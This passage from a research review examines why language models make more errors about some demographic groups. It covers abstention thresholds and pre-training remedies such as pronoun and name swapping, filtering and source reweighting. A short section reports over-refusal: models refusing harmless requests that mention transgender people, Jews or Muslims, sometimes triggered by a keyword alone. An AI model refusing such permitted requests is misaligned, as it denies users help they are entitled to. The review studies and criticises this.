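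Among answered questions, the overall error rate falls by a third, but the gap grows from 10 points to 12.7 and the ratio nearly doubles from 2 to 3.9. People asking about group B also lose 220 correct answers, compared with 40 for group A. Among all questions asked, however, the error rates are 4% and 12%, so the gap narrows to 8 points. A developer should therefore publish each group's refusal rate along with its error rate.

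*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that letting classifiers abstain more often raised average accuracy but helped most the groups that already had high accuracy. It lowered accuracy for some low-accuracy groups, because the models were more confident in their wrong answers for those groups than in their right ones. Models whose accuracy was more even across groups before abstaining had smaller disparities afterwards, so abstention works better as an addition to other remedies than as a substitute for them.

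Abstention does little to prevent errors in which a stereotyped association overrides the text, because models can be about as confident in those errors as in correct answers. It should work better when the model lacks facts about a person, if its confidence is low in those cases. But it replaces wrong answers with refusals, so the user still doesn't get a correct answer. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups, so abstention can amplify existing disparities.

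Fairness can also be a reason to abstain. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) cites a proof that a system forced to decide every case cannot always satisfy certain fairness criteria, such as equal rates of both false positives and false negatives across groups. The paper proposes withholding a prediction only when the data rule out every consistent prediction, so that a group is not penalised merely for being small.

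Unlike abstention, safety refusals do not depend on whether the model is likely to be right, so changing a confidence threshold would not correct group disparities in them. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found higher refusal rates for requests about transgender people, Jews and Muslims than for those about men or Christians. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that a demographic keyword alone can trigger a refusal of a harmless prompt.

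A developer can set a separate confidence threshold for each group. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tried this with three small models in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, using subjects and difficulty levels as the groups. For each group, they used test questions with known answers to choose the loosest threshold that they could be confident would keep the error rate below a limit. If a question doesn't meet its own group's threshold, the system can still answer it under the threshold for a broader group.

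When the mix of questions changed, using one threshold for all questions let the error rate exceed the limit in up to 47% of trials. Using a separate threshold for each group kept the error rate within the limit in all 500 trials for two of the models on a set of school science questions, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder exam, one of them answered none of the questions.

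Applying the method to groups of people would require knowing which group each question concerns and having enough test questions about that group. To be 95% confident that an error rate is at most 10%, a developer needs at least 29 answers with no mistakes. To have the same confidence about five groups at once, the developer needs 44 for each, because the 5% risk of being wrong must be split among them. The smallest groups may not have that many test questions, and the system must then either refuse questions about them or use a threshold based mostly on questions about other groups.

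## Which changes to pre-training could prevent the disparities?

Changing a model's pre-training text can weaken its stereotypes and help it learn particular facts. It is much less certain that this prevents gaps in error rates between groups, because the main experiments did not measure each group's errors after the models were adapted to a task. The best-tested change, swapping words such as "he" and "she", reduced gender stereotypes in several models. Filtering out offensive text may make errors more common for groups that the data barely cover. Adding text about those groups is the most direct remedy for missing facts, but it would not stop a strong association from overriding what an article says.

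Researchers can train a model from scratch on altered text, return to a checkpoint and repeat part of pre-training on it, or fine-tune a finished model on it. Fine-tuning takes by far the least compute, and most studies of debiased data do only that, as Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*. But a fine-tuned model has already learned from the original text, so these studies can't show what would have happened without it.

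### Swapping group words

Counterfactual data augmentation adds copies of training texts in which words that refer to a group are swapped. For example, "The engineer said she would review the code" becomes "The engineer said he would review the code". If every sentence about an engineer appears in both versions, the word "engineer" no longer predicts the pronoun. Some researchers replace the original sentence instead of adding a copy, which keeps the amount of text the same.

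Software that swaps words from a list often produces bad grammar, such as "he bent over to kiss him friends cheek". To avoid this, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, collected about 98,600 rewritten passages from crowdworkers and trained a model to imitate them. The model's rewrites are fluent but can be false. For example, it turned a passage about Queen Victoria into one about a King Victor who refused to see his mother at Buckingham Palace. A language model trained on enough such passages could learn false claims about British history.

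Görge and colleagues tried to prevent such mistakes by having a language model check each swap for grammar, facts and context. A human judge then reviewed 100 sentences for each method and attribute, and also counted it as correct when the method rightly left a sentence alone:

| | Correct decisions, simple swaps | Correct decisions, with checks | Sentences changed, simple swaps | Sentences changed, with checks |
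|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 40% | 77% | 38% | 16% |
| Age | 23% | 78% | 34% | 2% |
| Religion | 6% | 46% | 30% | 6% |

The checks made the swaps more accurate but left very few for age and religion. Gender is easier to swap because many sentences contain a gendered pronoun even when the person's gender is irrelevant. Writers usually mention a person's religion only when it matters, so changing "Muslim" to "Buddhist" leaves a sentence that no longer fits the surrounding text.

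Nationality probably resembles religion in this respect, since a text that mentions it often mentions cities, schools and relatives too. But a developer could swap the names and leave the other details unchanged. Ladhak and colleagues tested BART on a French athlete's biography with a Japanese name, and adding thousands of similar texts to the pre-training data might weaken the link between names and countries.

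Weakening that link would also cause errors in some cases. Suppose that an article makes "France" 20 times as likely as "Japan" after the words "was born in", while the person's name makes "Japan" 10 times as likely as "France". If the two effects multiply, "France" is twice as likely as "Japan", and a model that picks in proportion to these odds wrongly answers "Japan" a third of the time. If training on swapped names cuts the name's effect from 10 to 5, "France" becomes four times as likely and the error rate falls to 20%. But when the name is the model's only evidence and suggests the right country, accuracy falls from 91% to 83%.

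Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their method weakens every association with a group, including useful ones. *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover* (2023), which tested a related method, gives the example "She needs a gynecologist", where the person's gender matters.

### Repeating part of pre-training

By returning to a checkpoint, researchers can repeat part of pre-training and change only one thing about the text. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) did this with four models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They repeated the last 7% of pre-training on the same text in the same order, but changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also repeated the last 21%.

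On questions from WinoBias, all the retrained models chose the stereotyped pronoun less often than before, and the largest went from favouring stereotyped pronouns to favouring ones that contradict the stereotype. On CrowS-Pairs, gender bias fell at every model size, most clearly in the larger models, which had been more biased. The models predicted ordinary text about as well as before.

These are stereotype scores, not error rates. The change also went in only one direction, so the models may have just learned to write "she" more often. A model that always chose "she" would match the stereotype for nurses and contradict it for carpenters, so it would score 50% and appear unbiased on a test with equal numbers of each. This could explain part of the improvement, but not why the largest model came to favour pronouns that contradict the stereotype.

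In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and measured a difference in accuracy. They selected sentence pairs from WinoBias that a model got right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it didn't. They changed the pronouns in documents that mention the occupations in these pairs, making them feminine for male-dominated jobs and, in a separate run, masculine for female-dominated ones.

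The accuracy gap narrowed for both model sizes and both kinds of occupation. Nadkarni and colleagues found that even identical training runs gave different results, which they attribute to spreading the work over many processors. To reduce the risk of mistaking this variation for an effect, they ran each version three times and compared the results with models retrained on the unaltered text. The gap on the selected pairs is larger than it would be on the whole test.

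This is fairly direct evidence that pronouns in the training text can cause a gap in errors, but it does not show that the improvement lasts. The researchers altered the text for the smaller model between steps 5,500 and 6,000, when it had completed about 0.3% of pre-training, and tested it immediately afterwards. The gap might have returned if training had continued on ordinary text. They also tested the models only with a simple question, without fine-tuning them for a task.

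### Training from scratch on swapped text

Qian and colleagues used their rewriting model to change references to gender, race and age throughout RoBERTa's pre-training corpus, then trained a new model, FairBERTa, from scratch on the rewritten text. This took 256 graphics processors. They trained one version on 16 gigabytes of text and another on 160.

Most of the bias scores improved. One test compares the probabilities of sentences that differ only in a descriptive word for a person. With 16 gigabytes of text, the share of word pairs about gender that showed a significant difference fell from 36.1% to 19.9%. On CrowS-Pairs, however, the score for age rose from an almost neutral 50.6% to 63.2%. Qian and colleagues suggest that age is harder to rewrite because writers express it in many ways, such as "I was born 25 years ago".

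They then fine-tuned the models on classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, and measured how many predictions changed when they swapped the group words in the test examples. Some models were fine-tuned on ordinary examples and some on swapped ones, which makes it possible to compare a change to pre-training with a change to fine-tuning. The average share of predictions that changed was:

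| Text with swapped group words | 16 GB of pre-training text | 160 GB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75% | 4.66% |
| Pre-training only | 4.25% | 3.57% |
| Fine-tuning only | 4.08% | 3.23% |
| Both | 3.39% | 3.19% |

Changing the pre-training text made the classifiers more consistent, even after ordinary fine-tuning. Changing only the fine-tuning examples helped slightly more and took a tiny fraction of the computation. With 160 gigabytes of pre-training text, doing both was hardly better than changing the fine-tuning examples alone. The results for 16 gigabytes are more reliable because Qian and colleagues trained both models themselves, whereas for 160 gigabytes they compared FairBERTa with the published RoBERTa, which another team had trained.

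The share of changed predictions is not a group error rate, because it doesn't show whether a prediction changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, or which group was worse off. FairBERTa and RoBERTa had almost the same average score on the tasks themselves. The test may also favour FairBERTa because the same software generated the swaps for its training text and for the test examples.

### Fine-tuning on debiased text

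An improvement after fine-tuning on debiased text may come from the fine-tuning and not from the debiasing. Görge and colleagues tested this by also fine-tuning models on similar text that they had not debiased. For the debiased versions, they swapped gender words to make mentions of women and men more equal, and removed strongly stereotyped sentences. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| | RedditBias (0 is neutral) | BBQ bias score (0 is neutral) | Male words, stereotypically male jobs | Female words, stereotypically female jobs | Accuracy on HellaSwag |
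|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −4.75 | 0.112 | 79% | 71% | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary text | −1.16 | 0.016 | 80% | 60% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned on debiased text, simple swaps | −1.41 | 0.056 | 36% | 85% | 54.0% |
| Fine-tuned on debiased text, checked swaps | −1.55 | 0.077 | 53% | 74% | 54.6% |

Ordinary text worked even better than debiased text on the first two tests, though the debiased text seems to have worked well when compared only with the original model. All three kinds of fine-tuning also lowered the model's accuracy by about six points on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a text.

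Debiasing clearly changed how the models completed sentences about people in different jobs. Training on text with the checked swaps made male and female words almost equally common for stereotypically male jobs, while training on ordinary text did not. For stereotypically female jobs, female words were more common after training on the debiased text than after training on ordinary text. The researchers had mainly replaced male words with female ones, so the debiased text contained few new examples of men in these jobs.

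Görge and colleagues recommend debiasing data from pre-training onward where possible. They showed that a small amount of debiased text may not undo what a model has already learned, but did not test whether changing the pre-training text works better.

In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the damage that training on gender-swapped text does to a model's general ability. They swapped the gender words in news commentary, then had Llama 3 8B rewrite each sentence with more context. They discarded the 30% of rewrites whose meaning was most uncertain under the model they wanted to debias, and fine-tuned that model on the rest.

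The added context preserved more of the models' ability. Before fine-tuning, BERT preferred a meaningful continuation to a meaningless one 79.9% of the time. This fell to 68.4% with plain swaps but only to 78.7% with added context. BERT's stereotype score, for which 50 is neutral, fell from 60.0 before fine-tuning to 58.6 with plain swaps and 57.8 with added context. There was no version fine-tuned on ordinary text for comparison, so it is unclear how much of these small improvements came from the swaps.

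Parihar and colleagues also measured an actual difference in errors by comparing how often a classifier correctly identified the occupations of men and women from their biographies. For both BERT and GPT-2, the gap was about the same with the richer sentences as with plain swaps. The richer sentences therefore improved the models' language more than they reduced this disparity.

### What filters remove

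Developers routinely filter web text before pre-training to remove hate speech, pornography and low-quality pages. Filtering out stereotyped text could also reduce bias, but a filter may remove ordinary text about the people it is meant to protect. Lists of forbidden words are especially likely to do this because they ignore context.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* compared two such word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms, with two classifiers that detect offensive text, using sentences from about 103,000 English web documents. The list of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people. Its rates were 61.4% for women, 47.3% for men, and 99.3% for Central Americans. The slur list flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than those about cisgender people.

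The audit calculated these rates only for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. They therefore mostly show which filter flagged a sentence, not the share of all text about each group that the filters would remove. The confidence intervals also treat sentences as independent, although many can come from the same page, so the extreme rate for Central Americans may reflect a cluster of similar pages.

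Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the ones a filter had flagged. A classifier had marked one sentence as toxic that described how a doctor scrapes the skin to examine a wart. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the filters may be right more often on typical text. The audit did not involve training any models, so it cannot show how the removed text would have affected errors.

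Filtering is likely to harm a group that is already thinly covered, because removing a few documents can erase a fact from the training data. Suppose that some facts about a group appear in exactly two documents each, and that a filter removes 40% of the documents about that group at random. Then 16% of these facts disappear entirely, 48% remain in one document and 36% remain in both. If the filter removes 10% of the documents about another group, the shares for similar facts are 1%, 18% and 81%. The first group is left with more facts that appear once or never in the training data, and the model is most likely to get those facts wrong.

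Removing relevant documents from the training data can stop a model from learning to answer some questions. Nadkarni and colleagues took science questions that OLMo 2 7B had just learned to answer and used keyword search to find related documents in the text it had been trained on immediately before. When they replaced those documents and repeated that part of training, the model answered 50.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.6% when they repeated it with the original text. They chose the documents for their relevance to the questions, so an ordinary filter would have a much weaker effect on any one set of questions.

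Efforts to remove toxicity can also make a model worse at processing a dialect. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. One detoxification method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in the English typically used by white Americans, and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Stronger detoxification also widened the gap between African American English and white-aligned English. The method steers a finished model's output and doesn't filter its training text, but a filter that mistakes African American English for toxicity could cause similar harm by removing examples the model would learn from.

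Filtering before pre-training has another trade-off. Görge and colleagues describe an experiment with 1.5-billion-parameter models in which filtering out toxic text made the models write less of it but also made them worse at recognising it. A moderation tool built on such a model might miss more abuse.

### Giving some sources more weight

Developers can also change how often a model sees each kind of text. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, set these proportions automatically for the Pile, which combines 22 sources such as Wikipedia, medical papers and computer code. Their method has three steps:

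1. They train a small reference model on the default mixture.
2. They train a second small model with group DRO, treating each source as a group. For each source they calculate the excess loss, which is the second model's loss minus the reference model's. They update the sources' weights from these excess losses, with a step size of 1. The final mixture uses each source's average weight over the whole run.
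3. They train the large model on text sampled in these proportions.

Subtracting the reference model's loss keeps the method from giving extra weight to text that is merely unpredictable. Suppose sources A and B start with equal weights. The second model has a loss of 3.0 on A and 2.0 on B, while the reference model has 2.9 on A and 1.5 on B. Ordinary group DRO would favour A because its loss is higher. But the excess losses are 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, so the new weights are about 0.40 and 0.60, favouring B, where the reference model's lower loss shows that there is more to learn.

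Reweighting the Pile's 22 sources raised the share of general web pages from 11% to 61% and cut the share of one collection of medical papers from 11% to 0.5%. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the new mixture scored 6.5 points higher on average across five tasks, mostly question answering, than one trained on the default mixture. It also predicted text from all 22 sources better, including those with reduced weights. Finding the weights took 8% as much computation as training the large model.

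However, changing the weight given to each source doesn't necessarily correct the balance between groups of people. A general web crawl contains text about almost everyone, so giving it more weight doesn't change the proportions of nationalities within it. Cutting the medical papers could remove some of the little text that links certain diseases with Indigenous people.

A developer could apply the same method to languages, since most documents are in a single language. Applying it to groups of people would be harder because a news article may mention several groups, and someone would have to label them all. The method might also give too little extra weight to groups that the training data barely covers. If neither model learns much about such a group, both may have a high loss on its text, and the difference between their losses could be small.

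Giving a small collection more weight also means repeating the same documents. Repetition can help a model remember the facts in those documents, but it cannot add facts they lack. *RobustDebias* used its form of group DRO only in fine-tuning because it considers changes to pre-training too costly for large models.

### Adding the missing facts

Nadkarni and colleagues also tested whether extra documents help a model learn simple facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". They identified facts that the OLMo 2 models learned in one stretch of early training, then moved documents that mention both a fact's subject and its answer into the preceding stretch. The moved documents replaced 1% to 10% of the text in that earlier stretch.

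The models learned many of the targeted facts earlier than they otherwise would have, while their accuracy on other facts barely changed. Removing such documents had the opposite effect, but accuracy remained 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. Only removing every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer prevented learning completely. Documents that mention a person without stating the fact in question may therefore help, perhaps by connecting the person to other things the model knows.

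Each version was run five times, so this is good evidence that added text causes learning. But the models normally learned these facts within the first few thousand steps, so the facts are hardly rare. The experiment also moved existing documents instead of adding new ones, and it did not compare groups of people. A test of group disparities would add facts about people who barely appear in the corpus and check whether the model could still recall those facts at the end of training.

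More training on the same text is unlikely to prevent the disparities. Biderman and colleagues tracked how well the Pythia models solved multiplication problems with numbers that were common or rare in the Pile, the models' training data. The gap in accuracy between the most and least common numbers widened during training. The study tested arithmetic rather than facts about people, but a model's accuracy on groups that the data rarely mention could fall behind in the same way as the model gets better at everything else.

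For languages with little text on the web, the quality of the added text matters as much as its quantity. Biderman and colleagues trained Pythia only on English, partly because large multilingual collections can be of dubious quality and they did not feel qualified to check them. They found only weak signs that adding languages makes a model worse in English, which is another common concern. BLOOM, a multilingual model, did worse than comparable English models on three tests but not on five others.

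A developer could also use a language model to rephrase rare facts in many ways or translate them into the languages where they are missing. Both would give the model being trained more chances to learn each fact, but they would also repeat any error in the source or the translation. Even accurate biographies of Vietnamese people could strengthen the link between their names and Vietnam, which might lead the model to make more errors about a French athlete with a Vietnamese name.

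### An experiment that could settle the question

To test whether a change to pre-training prevents disparities, researchers would have to train pairs of models from scratch that differ only in that change, adapt them in the same ways and compare each group's error rates. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) showed that such pairs are feasible by using the same data to train models that fill in masked words and models that predict the next word. The models that fill in words chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often. This difference would have been hard to interpret if the training text had also differed.

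For the nationality errors, a useful experiment would include four versions of the pre-training text. If the two explanations for uneven errors are right, the results should look like this:

| Pre-training text | Summaries of biographies with changed names | Questions answered from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Most errors for Asian names | Most errors for rarely mentioned people |
| Names swapped between countries | Fewer errors, smaller gap | Possibly more errors |
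| Names swapped within each country | Little change | Possibly more errors |
| More documents about rarely mentioned people | Little change, or more errors | Fewer errors, smaller gap |

The version with names swapped within each country is a control. It contains as many edits and false statements as the version with names swapped between countries, but keeps the link between names and nationalities. If both versions reduced the errors equally, the improvement would have to come from something other than weakening that link.

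The researchers would then adapt every version by prompting, low-rank adaptation and full fine-tuning on the same news summaries. They would also need a version with unchanged pre-training that is fine-tuned on swapped names, since FairBERTa's results suggest that this might work equally well for far less money. They would report the error rate, refusal rate and answer quality for each group, so that readers could see whether a gap closed because the model got worse for the better-served groups.

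Each version would need several training runs. Suppose the gap between Asian names and names from the Americas varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With five runs of each version, the standard error of the difference between two versions is 2 × √(2/5), or about 1.3 points. The difference would then have to be about 3 points to be statistically significant. A single pair of models could easily differ by that much by chance.

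Pre-training twenty models with a billion parameters each would be expensive but possible, since other teams have already trained 25 models of that size on different mixtures of text. The experiment should also include at least one larger model, because the pronoun change in Pythia had different effects at different model sizes.

If swapping names weakened the association but left the error rates after fine-tuning unchanged, that would be strong evidence that the association does not cause the errors in summaries. If the errors fell when the model was prompted but not when it was fine-tuned, the remedy would depend on how a developer plans to use the model. A first step that needs less compute would be to repeat the last part of an open model's pre-training with swapped names, fine-tune both this version and the original to summarise news, and count the wrong nationalities in their summaries.
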